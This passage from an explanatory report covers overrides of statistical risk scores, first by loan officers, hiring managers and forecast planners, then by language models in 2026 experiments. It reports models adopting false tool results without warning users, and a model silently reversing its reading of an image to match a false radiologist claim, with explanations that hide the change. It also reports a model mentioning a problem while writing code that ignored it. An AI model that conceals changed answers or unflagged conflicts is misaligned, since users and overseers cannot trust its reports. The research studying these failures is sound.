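| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.2 |
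| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.4 |
| Officer and borrower share a hometown | 5.0% | −1.1 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | 55.1% | −0.7 |
| Officer has little experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.7 |
| Approval came in the last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.6 |

One officer noted that an applicant had a court case pending but was the plaintiff. A lawsuit usually suggests higher risk, so this kind of detail can correct a misleading fact in the data. Explanations of lawsuits and offers of family support mattered more when the model had recommended refusal. These are correlations, and officers may have written more about borrowers who were better in other ways. Still, the helpful details are specific enough to check, and an assistant could find many of them if the officer recorded them.

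Local knowledge also seems to help mortgage lenders. Jiang, Lee and Maingi (2026), in *Credit Without Proximity*, linked American mortgage applications to loan officers and later repayment. Officers near the borrower approved more applications, and their loans performed no worse. If these officers had simply been more lenient, their loans should have performed worse. According to UCLA Anderson Review, local officers know about employers, industries and neighbourhoods, which can lead them to approve a borderline application. The study compares nearby officers with distant ones, so it does not isolate cases where an officer overrode a score.

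In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a randomised experiment in which a lender assigned each car loan application to either a machine or a human underwriter with equal probability. Automated underwriting earned 10.2% more profit per loan and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on riskier and more complex ones. These underwriters worked in place of the machine, so the experiment did not test overrides.

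Instructions may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when their employer encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations.

### Sales targets and altered inputs

The Chinese lender displayed each officer's progress on a large screen, and officers behind their colleagues added less value. In July 2024 it began to evaluate officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months. Soft information then contributed more to profit, and the losses associated with shared hometowns and Friday afternoons were no longer detectable. But officers who were behind on approvals still did worse, and the losses on complex applications grew. There was no comparison group, so other changes during the year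 may explain part of the shift.

Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a change in the opposite direction, in which a large bank moved some small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. These officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the likelihood of default rose by 28%.

Banning overrides does not stop loan officers from influencing lending decisions. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined 242,011 consumer loan applications at a European bank that did not allow overrides. Software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24, and the bank refused anyone rated worse than the cut-off. But officers entered the data and could change an entry and request a new rating. Their bonuses depended on the loans they made and did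 not fall if borrowers defaulted. The bank's official records kept only the final attempt, but a separate risk system stored every attempt, generally without the officers' knowledge.

In one application for a €4,000 loan, an officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one step worse than the cut-off of 11, so the application failed. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. When the officer changed the debts to €19,000, it failed again. The officer then put the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

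Other officers might have been correcting honest mistakes, so the researchers looked at defaults. A loan with accurate data should perform like other loans with the same rating, however many attempts the officer needed. Among loans that only just passed the cut-off of 11, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those with one or two. Before January 2009 the cut-off was 14, and the rates at that rating were 12.2% and 7.1%. The difference was not significant at ratings further from the cut-off, where officers had less reason to alter the data.

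The extra attempts also shifted to the new cut-off when the bank moved it. Applications that first received a 12 passed under the old rule but failed under the new one, and officers made an average of 0.83 more attempts on them after the change. In a later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues estimate that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

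Changing an input can therefore amount to an unrecorded override, so a lender whose records show no overrides may still have many. An assistant that rechecked inputs only for applicants who failed could distort the results even if every correction were accurate, because mistakes that had helped other applicants pass would remain.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Loan officers may have private information but poor incentives. A study of hiring suggests a way to tell which influences their decisions more. Managers who overrule a hiring test more often should end up with better workers if they do so only when they know something useful, and with worse workers if they are often biased or mistaken.

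Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, applied this reasoning to 15 firms that hired people for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they preferred. The main measure of success was how long workers stayed. Half left within about three months, although the firms had spent several weeks training them. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, so the test contained useful information.

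For each worker hired, the researchers counted one exception for every higher-rated applicant who went unhired. They divided the total by the largest number possible, because a manager with few green applicants has little choice. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Hiring the yellow ahead of the two remaining greens makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one-third.

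Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed about 6% less time. The study compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. In the six firms that supplied data on hourly output, exceptions did not lead to more productive hires either.

Some rejected applicants were hired by the same firm a month or more later, so the researchers could see how long they stayed. Green applicants who had been passed over stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The greens whom firms eventually hired may also have been better than those they never hired, which would make the managers' exceptions look worse than they were.

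The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a green applicant turned the job down. The main result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such refusals were less likely to explain an exception. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, and the jobs involved no teamwork. A manager might have more useful knowledge about applicants for a complex job.

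Frequent overrides were a warning sign in this study, but not among the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, where better and worse judges overrode their tool about equally often. An override rate is a reason to check outcomes, but it can't replace checking them.

### Small changes and optimistic ones

Companies that supply goods often use software to forecast demand from past sales, then let a planner adjust the forecast, since the planner may know about something like a coming promotion. The planner will find out roughly how much customers bought whether the adjustment raised or lowered the forecast, so missing outcomes are much less of a problem than in lending.

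In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) analysed planners' adjustments to forecasts at four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it and was more often in the wrong direction, which suggests a general bias towards optimism. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) concluded from more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies that planners adjust too often.

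Large and small adjustments may differ because planners usually need a definite reason, such as a promotion, to double a forecast, but might change it by 3% on a hunch. A company could therefore tell planners to leave a forecast alone unless they have a reason to change it substantially. The same caution applies to risk scores near a threshold, although mistakes there do less harm because both decisions are expected to turn out almost equally well.

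### Giving every opinion the same weight

Even people without a sales target may use private information badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they know anything useful:

final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction

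Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and a planner always gives her own view a weight of 30%. She knows that a promotion should add 60 units to sales of the first product, so she predicts 160. Her final forecast is 118, which is far too low. She has no special knowledge of the second product, but guesses 130 from the same sales history that the algorithm used, which moves her final forecast to 109 for no good reason. She should have predicted 160 for the first product and 100 for the second.

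No single weight solves both problems, because telling the planner to trust the algorithm more would improve the second forecast but make the first one worse.

In experiments, people who predicted demand with an algorithm's help tended to average its predictions with their own. When the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, participants could work out what it was missing, and their departures from its predictions became more accurate. Errors fell further when the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked.

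*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests that companies ask people how far to adjust an algorithm's forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. A person making a complete forecast has to reprocess the data the algorithm has already used, and will probably do so less consistently. The paper proves, for simplified models of forecasting, that because of this random error, asking only for the adjustment produces more accurate predictions. For the bleeding patient on blood thinners, a hospital would ask how much the drug should change the 3.4% estimate instead of asking for a new estimate of his risk.

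## Do language models defer to a statistical tool too much or too little?

Language models can defer to a statistical tool too much, repeating its answer whatever else the case file contains, or too little, abandoning it because of a striking story. Experiments published in 2026 found examples of both, and the results depend heavily on the model, the task and how the model receives the tool's answer.

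*Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies two terms from automation research to language models. An error of commission means following incorrect advice, and an error of omission means missing a problem that the tool did not flag. If an assistant reads that a bleeding patient scores 1 and never considers his blood thinners, it risks an error of omission.

Psychologists test for the opposite failure, neglect of the base rate, by giving people a base rate and a vivid description. In a version that *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) puts to language models, Jack is a careful, ambitious man of 45 who has no interest in politics and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Someone drew his description at random from a set describing 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the model has to estimate the probability that he is an engineer. The description is evidence, so an answer above 70% may be reasonable.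 To detect neglect of the base rate, a researcher has to ask again with 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds that Jack is an engineer should then fall by a factor of about 5.4, however strong the evidence in the description is. A person or model that gives the same answer both times is ignoring the base rate.

### Ratings and bets

A model's stated trust in algorithms is a poor predictor of how it will treat one. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models from 2024 or earlier to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as diagnosing disease and predicting reoffending. All eight rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

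The researchers then showed the same models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two forecasters. One was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The expert was the more accurate one in half the trials, so a model that went by the record would have backed each equally often. On reoffending, the models backed the algorithm in 70% of trials. On heart disease, they backed the algorithm in 53% and the cardiologist in 35%, and made no choice in the rest. When both forecasters were algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the words "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the bias.

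In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger and smaller versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The table, calculated from the study's regression coefficients, shows how often a model would pick the better forecaster in a typical task.

| Models | Better forecaster | 2024 models | January 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Human | 31% | 93% |
| Smaller | Algorithm | 78% | 98% |
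| Larger | Human | 68% | 96% |
| Larger | Algorithm | 97% | Over 99% |

The newer models mostly followed the record. They may still slightly favour the algorithm when betting, but the difference could be due to chance. Their trust ratings also changed. The average gap between the algorithm and the human was close to zero, and the models now rated the algorithm higher more often than not.

These bets were easier than an assistant's job. The two forecasters had very different records, and the model had to choose one of them for the next case. An assistant usually has a score that is right on average, and must work out which few cases justify overriding it.

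### Copying a predictor's answer

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, tested how a language model uses a statistical predictor's output. The task was to assign each research paper to one of 40 subjects, using a network of about 169,000 papers linked by citations. The researchers trained a predictor on the network, froze it, and let a language model consult it. The language model could also read each paper's title and abstract. On request, the tool returned either a subject with a confidence level or a separate score meant to flag papers that the predictor had probably misclassified.

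The largest model's final answers matched the predictor's 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on the kind of paper. In 83% of cases, it called the tool exactly once, to get the subject, and never requested the warning score. Only 17% to 37% of its answers matched those it gave without any tool.

Deference grew with model size. The model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the predictor about 60% of the time, the 3-billion model 97%, and the 7-billion model 98%. An even smaller model could barely operate the tool. All these models are small and come from one family, Qwen2.5, so the trend may not continue in the much larger models a hospital might use. The instructions also told the models to consult their tools before answering.

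Copying the predictor was usually sensible here, because it was right on 30% to 71% of papers, while the largest model without tools was right on 16% to 42%. An assistant that agreed with a good score 98% of the time might be following Meehl's advice. To show that it defers too much, we need cases where it had good reason to depart from the score but didn't.

Such cases existed, but they were hard to recognise in advance. Among papers whose neighbours in the network mostly shared their subject, the predictor was right 71% of the time, and a language model that could look up the neighbours' subjects was right 81%. The model had these tools in separate runs, so it never had to choose between them. The researchers then tried a simple rule that used the lookup when the neighbours mostly agreed and the predictor otherwise. Accuracy rose to 83% for this group but fell for other papers, and overall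 accuracy dropped from 48.1% to 47.5%.

Wang and Vemuri also compared the copying model with an ideal chooser that was right whenever any of the available approaches gave the right answer. They estimate that using standard warning signs, such as low confidence or disagreement among neighbours, could close at most a third of the gap between the two. So a more sceptical model would not have done much better without better evidence of when the predictor was wrong.

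### False results from a tool

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools: web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They deliberately altered the tools' results and counted how often the false content appeared in the final answer. One question was about the German chancellor, and a plausible false result named a former chancellor.

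| Tool | Adopted a plausible false result | Adopted it on questions the model could answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summary by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Even when the search results gave an answer that belonged to a completely different question, such as "11" in response to a question about the chancellor's name, models adopted it 12.6% of the time.

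The researchers also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 with a subset of the questions. These models adopted about half of the plausible false results. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted the false result 33% to 40% of the time.

Some of these errors are understandable, because it is reasonable to rely on a search engine for facts that change. The arithmetic errors are harder to excuse, because GPT-5.4 mini solved 93% of the problems by itself but adopted a false result on 49% of the ones it could solve. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on only 7%, so not all models share this weakness.

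In a test of six models, Yang and colleagues found that false numbers appeared in 40% of answers when they came from a code tool, but in only 2% when the user supplied the same numbers in a message. The models also had different opportunities to use tools in the two conditions, so the source may not explain the whole difference.

A small medical experiment found a difference in the opposite direction. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, asked four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images and then gave them a false finding. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, abandoned one of its 13 correct answers when the false finding came from an image-analysis tool, and ten when a message attributed it to a radiologist. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, abandoned more than 80% of its correct answers in both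 conditions. The tool's finding came as structured data that the model had requested, while the radiologist's came as ordinary text, so the study can't separate the effect of the source from that of the format.

Claude Opus 5 resisted the tool partly by ignoring it. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false. The study's figures imply that it answered at most 14 of the 18 cases correctly when all the tool's findings were true. A model that ignores every tool will also resist false findings, so such resistance is not enough to show good judgement.

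### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

A model may use a false result even when its written reasoning contains signs that the result is wrong. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where the models had adopted a false result from the code tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these cases and included the correct number in 64% to 73%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning to the user.

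Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested whether 12 models would use suggested answers that they judged to be wrong. In separate trials, they asked each model to check a suggested answer and to solve the problem after being given that suggestion. In logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

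They describe a model's choice between its own answer and a tool's with a formula, which can be written as:

final odds = (initial odds)^w × strength of the tool's evidence

The odds compare the tool's answer with the model's own. The exponent w measures how much of its initial confidence the model keeps. Under Bayes' rule, w should be 1, but the measured values on arithmetic questions were between 0.20 and 0.65.

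Suppose a model initially favours its own answer over the tool's by 9 to 1, and the tool is reliable enough to multiply the odds of the tool's answer by 4. The model should still prefer its own answer by 9 to 4. But if w is 0.4, the initial 9 shrinks to 9^0.4, or about 2.4, and the model prefers the tool's answer by 4 to 2.4 because it has discounted what it already knew, even though the tool's evidence is no stronger.

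Models were also more easily persuaded by wrong answers that they already found plausible. If a score and an assistant tend to make the same mistake, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

A model's written reasons may give no sign that it changed its answer. In one of the imaging cases, Claude Opus 5 first described both sides of the diaphragm as normally curved. After receiving the false claim, it reported that the curve was gone, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". It cited the image in its explanation but didn't mention that it had just described the same image differently. Roy and colleagues found that models almost never acknowledged a disagreement when they explained why they had abandoned an answer.

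### Instructions, labels and further training

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies. The table shows the average effect of adding an instruction for six models.

| Instruction | Accuracy with true search results | Adopted false search results | Adopted false code results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 94.2% | 75.4% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with your own knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
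| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 30.4% |
| Report any conflict | 93.3% | 72.0% | 38.6% |

Telling models to compare search results with their own knowledge did the most to keep them from adopting false ones, but it also made them reject some true ones. Asking models for further checks helped less with search but did not reduce accuracy. None of the instructions came close to solving the problem.

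Reliability labels had a small effect. Models adopted 70% of the false search results marked as low reliability and 75% of those marked as high reliability. This suggests that an assistant may not adjust its trust in a score much when told that the score is out of date. However, the test used one-word labels and six mostly small models, and a detailed account of a score's calibration might work better.

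Further training on examples of good and bad responses reduced three open models' adoption of false tool results by at most 4.7 percentage points, and the model that improved most also became less accurate when the results were true. Directly changing a model's internal signals helped in some cases, but strong changes reduced accuracy even when the tool was right.

### Deciding when to check

One recent model almost always made the best decisions about relying on a partner when it had all the necessary numbers. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner. At each of three stages, the model chooses an action, such as delegating a job, checking the partner's work or taking over. The scenarios include the relevant probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every stage. GPT-5.6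 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

The weaker models often tested too much. In 32 of the scenarios where models could test a partner, the test was not worth its cost, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for it in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce their expected losses by only 0.046. More than half of the needless tests could not have improved the decision, whatever the result.

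Models can also respond to evidence in the right direction but choose too much protection. In one pair of scenarios, the best choice was an ordinary contract if the partner had succeeded and a performance-based one if it had failed. Two models chose the performance-based contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed one after a failure. An assistant with the same habit might correctly see that a detail raises a patient's risk, then recommend a monitored bed even though the risk is still below the threshold for one.

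GPT-5.6 Sol's performance suggests that the remaining difficulty for strong models may be getting the numbers. A case file does not include the likelihood ratio of each detail, or how much of that detail the score already accounts for.

### New evidence and old estimates

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used real intensive-care records with known outcomes. A model estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, then updated its estimate as later measurements arrived. In one experiment, the researchers kept the current measurements the same and changed only the earlier estimate shown to the model. Raising that earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average.

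Whether a 26-point shift is too large depends on where the earlier number came from. In this experiment the number was arbitrary, so ideally it would have had no effect. If it had been a well-validated risk estimate and the measurements added nothing new, the new estimate should have moved by the full 80 points. A model that gives every supplied number the same moderate weight will defer too much to careless guesses and too little to good scores.

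The model's estimate also changed more in response to bad news than to good news. Strong signs of worsening breathing raised it by 45 points, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26. Part of the difference arose because many estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but some of it remained after the researchers adjusted for that. An assistant with this tendency would override the tool upward too often, as the probation staff in Ontario and Quebec did.

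These controlled experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model that could barely predict ventilation (AUC 0.545 without its earlier estimates and 0.541 with them). In tests with natural sequences of estimates, access to their own earlier estimates increased the average error of all eight models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. Telling Qwen3-8B to consider the current evidence first, or warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong, slightly reduced that estimate's influence but did not make the predictions more accurate.

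### Base rates and vivid details

Recent models can combine a base rate with new evidence when they are given the numbers. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B all gave nearly perfect answers to problems of this kind. For example, if a condition affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of people without the condition, a person who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of having it.

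When the same kind of information appeared in a story, the average error was 11 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 30 for Qwen3-8B. Each figure comes from only four problems, and both models are much weaker than the best current ones. But Qwen3-8B had been almost perfect when the numbers were set out, so it could do the calculation and still get it wrong from a story. Asking GPT-4o mini to write down the starting risk, the effect of the evidence and then the final answer reduced its error to about 6 points. A hospital could ask an assistant for the same steps.

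Models may also criticise people for using base rates that they use themselves. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and then said that one of them had performed surgery. The models combined this evidence with their base rates for men and women about as well as people do. But when asked to judge a person who had reasoned the same way, they condemned that person more harshly than human participants did. An assistant might therefore use a base rate in its own estimate but criticise a doctor for mentioning it.

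A sympathetic story does not always sway a model. In Posner (2026), *Judge AI*, language models decided a case adapted from a war-crimes tribunal. Legally irrelevant sympathy influenced human judges but not the models. The law had already settled that sympathy should not count, but an assistant reading a triage file has to work out for itself whether a moving detail predicts anything.

### From quizzes to bail and triage

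A model can sometimes catch a false answer to a quiz or an arithmetic problem because it knows the right one. But no general knowledge would tell it whether a defendant with a bail score of 15% will miss his hearing. It may notice that a score does not match its recorded inputs, as call workers in Allegheny County apparently did, but it can't check the risk estimate itself from one case.

In the tests with false results, the tool was always wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have looked ideal. The same model would discard good estimates from a validated score. The experiment with research papers is closer to triage because the predictor was useful but imperfect. But its 98% agreement rate doesn't show how often an assistant would follow a bleeding score, since the models were small and a paper's abstract is very different from a patient's notes.

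A model's advice can omit a problem that appears in its reasoning. This finding is the most likely to generalize because it held in several kinds of task. How a score is presented probably matters in other settings too, although the direction of the effect may differ. A hospital would have to test whether its assistant gives a score the same weight when a tool returns it as when a nurse types it into the notes.

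No model in these experiments had to weigh a validated score against a real case file with a known outcome. Zeng and Zhang had real records and outcomes, but the number they supplied was artificial. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for suspected appendicitis in children that uses both a doctor's written description and a statistical score. The language model extracts the score's inputs from the description, a separate program calculates the score, and the model reports it. The designers deliberately did not have the language model estimate the risk itself.

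A hospital could run the missing experiment on old records by giving an assistant the scores and notes of several thousand patients with bleeding and asking for a risk estimate and a recommendation for each. It would then add or remove one detail at a time and compare the change in the assistant's estimate with the change that the outcome data justify. Suppose that blood thinners raise the risk for patients who score 1 from 3.4% to 6%. An assistant that stays at 3.4% defers too much to the score, and one that jumps to 20% defers too little. The hospital should also test vivid details that predict nothing and details that the score already counts, neither of which should change the estimate. The experiment would be harder to run on bail files because they show outcomes only for defendants who were released (the problem of selective labels).

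## Can a language model find predictive information in a case file that the score lacks?

An assistant can improve on a score only if its reading of the file helps predict the outcome among cases with the same score. Alur and colleagues applied this test to emergency physicians' decisions about patients with the same bleeding score. If the patients an assistant marks as worrying need treatment no more often than others with that score, its reading adds no predictive information at that score, even if it predicts outcomes well across all the hospital's patients.

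Few hospitals have enough patients at each score to check this directly, so researchers usually fit one equation to all the cases:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds from the score + c × the assistant's reading

If c clearly differs from zero, the reading adds information. The next step is to check whether including it improves the AUC and calibration on new cases. A stricter test also includes the exact value of each of the score's inputs, so that the assistant gets no credit for details a better formula could use.

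Many studies instead test whether a language model predicts better than a statistical one. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* found that older GPT models ranked patients much less accurately than statistical models trained on local hospital data, even when given worked examples. That was a good reason not to replace the statistical models, but, as with doctors, a less accurate predictor can still add information. And if a language model did predict better, it might only be making better use of the same facts.

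Agreement with experts shows that the model reads a file as they would, but their reading may not predict anything the score misses.

### A null result on recidivism

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) ran a test of this kind on 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, D.C. They wanted to better predict who would be arrested again within four years, because better predictions make the estimated effect of a treatment more precise.

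The researchers first asked GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, whether each defendant would reoffend. It answered no every time, so they had it compare defendants in pairs. They used a conventional statistical model to predict each person's risk from the recorded facts, then sorted people with similar predictions into ten groups of about 100. Within each group, GPT-4o mini compared every pair twice, once in each order, and chose the person it judged more likely to reoffend. Each defendant's risk score was the number of times they were chosen. Adding this score to the recorded facts and the statistical model's predictions did not significantly improve the prediction of rearrest.

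The model had little to find in this data. It received each defendant's demographic details, past arrests and past convictions, all of which were already in the equation. It had no police report or interview, so it could add only its general knowledge about crime. It relied mainly on criminal history, which often predicts reoffending but did not in this sample. Even age, the most useful recorded fact, was a weak predictor. The result is a reason not to ask an assistant for a second opinion on the score's own inputs, but it can't show what a model would find in a full case file.

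General knowledge helped slightly in another of their tests. GPT-4o mini used recorded facts about algebra students, including an earlier test score, to compare them. Its choices improved predictions of the students' later scores. The improvement was statistically significant, but only equivalent to having 3% more students in the trial.

Text made a larger difference for 1,248 scientific papers, whose few recorded facts included the number of authors and whether the paper was a review. GPT-4o mini read the titles and abstracts, then compared papers on likely citations and on ten qualities such as writing quality. For papers in the journal *Science*, the resulting scores helped almost as much as a 50% larger sample would have, which implies that the squared prediction error fell by about a third. The comparisons of the ten qualities helped more than the direct guesses about citations, which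 makes it less likely that the improvement came from later citation counts the model had seen in training.

### Adding text to recorded data

Several studies have added much richer text to recorded facts about people. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used about 206,000 short messages in which residents of low-security correctional facilities praised or corrected one another. *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* (Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Llama 4 Scout to extract facts such as other illnesses, pain and difficulty moving from the notes of 3,522 cancer patients. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) added clinical notes to vital signs and laboratory results.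 *Predicting treatment retention in medication for opioid use disorder* combined 193 recorded facts with 13 that a language model had found in patients' notes.

The table shows how well each set of data ranked people. The figures for cancer and opioid treatment are C-indexes, which resemble the AUC but measure how well a model predicts who will have the event sooner.

| Outcome | Recorded data | Recorded data alone | With text |
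|---|---|---|---|
| Reincarceration within three years | Facts known on entry | Just above 0.50 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Death, lung cancer | Stage, age and sex | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Death, colon cancer | Stage, age and sex | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration in intensive care | Vital signs and laboratory results | 0.760 | 0.786 |
| Leaving opioid treatment | 193 recorded facts | 0.61–0.64 | 0.63–0.65 |

The messages improved prediction most for reincarceration, where the recorded facts were almost useless, as they were for the defendants in Washington. The messages described how people had behaved during stays of up to six months. With them, the prediction was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many American courts have used, has been in published results. The study doesn't show that the messages would improve on COMPAS, and a bail file rarely contains months of comments from people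 who live with the defendant.

The cancer study started from a stronger rule. Doctors stage a tumour by its size and its spread to lymph nodes and other organs, and they usually judge a patient's prospects by the stage. For colon cancer, stage alone had a C-index of 0.59. Adding age and sex raised it to 0.66, and adding the notes raised it to 0.70, so only the last 0.04 came from the notes.

Kiermeyer and colleagues also compared patients at the same stage. Llama 4 Scout rated each patient's physical condition from 0 to 100, and the researchers split the patients at each stage into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half. Among lung cancer patients, survival differed significantly between the halves at three of the four stages. For both cancers, patients whose notes showed impaired mobility died at about 1.8 times the rate of other patients, after adjustment for stage, age, sex and the model's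 other findings. The notes also made the predicted survival probabilities more accurate, as measured by the Brier score.

The hospital may already have recorded some of this information. It had a standard rating of physical fitness for 1,657 of the 2,708 lung cancer patients, but the comparison model didn't include it. If that rating predicts survival as well as Llama's reading does, the hospital can simply combine it with the cancer stage.

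The same study shows that agreement with experts is not enough to justify an override. The model's findings matched expert annotations fairly well in a sample of 50 patients with each cancer. Yet the lung cancer patients it labelled "high-risk" died at a 29% lower rate than the others after the same adjustment, so in these data the label would have been a poor reason to override the score upward.

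Text also seems to improve predictions in lending and social services. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) found that most models combining loan text with structured data predicted default better than models using either alone. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite a study of housing placements in which summaries of outreach workers' notes improved predictions.

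A model that ranks patients better can still give unusable probabilities. In the intensive-care study, the model that read the notes had the best calibration of the three deep-learning models tested, but its expected calibration error was 0.213, meaning that its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by about 21 percentage points on average. A hospital would have to recalibrate it before using it with a fixed threshold.

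In every study in the table, a statistical model learned from past outcomes how much weight to give the text. An assistant that reads one file and decides how much a detail matters has a harder task. The results therefore support using a language model to find details more than using it to weight them. Meehl's study of judges' ratings supports the same conclusion.

### Notes that reveal the decision

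A model can also appear to predict an outcome because someone has already written it down. If a nurse notes that a patient is waiting for a lift home, the model can predict discharge from that note alone. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) trained a language model on clinical notes, identified the words that revealed discharge plans, and masked them. The retrained model made more cautious predictions and was better calibrated, although its AUC did not consistently improve.

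A fair test of an assistant should use only text that would be available when it gives its advice. Some of that text will still contain the doctor's own opinion. If the assistant warns about a patient because the doctor recorded her own concern, the doctor may take the warning as independent support and count her own judgement twice.

Successful treatment can also make worrying notes appear to predict nothing. Zhang and Coston describe a partial remedy for outcomes that past decisions have changed. Let T be 1 for people who received an intervention and 0 for the others, let X be the facts known about them, and let Y(0) be the outcome they would have without it. Then:

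expected Y(0) given X = expected recorded outcome given X, among people with T = 0

The analyst trains the model only on people who did not receive the intervention. This works if X includes everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and if some people with each set of facts went without the intervention. Notes can make the first condition more plausible, because they contain some of what the decision maker knew.

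Language models often mishandle this problem when they write the analysis. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without guidance, the five newest models handled the problem correctly in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, they mentioned the problem in their explanation but wrote code that ignored it. When the request specified what to estimate, the necessary assumption and the method, the 11 models got it right at least 99% of the time. A hospital that asks an assistant to test the value of its own readings should specify the same three things.

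### Correcting a forecast from context

Forecasting comes closer to overriding, because a language model can receive a finished statistical forecast and change it, as human planners do.

*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 71 forecasting tasks with written context, such as a note that past readings of zero came from maintenance periods. The models received a statistical forecast and had to change only the parts that the context affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut the average error of one system's forecasts from 0.49 to 0.11, while Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, raised it to 0.63. Most of the models tested improved on the statistical forecast.

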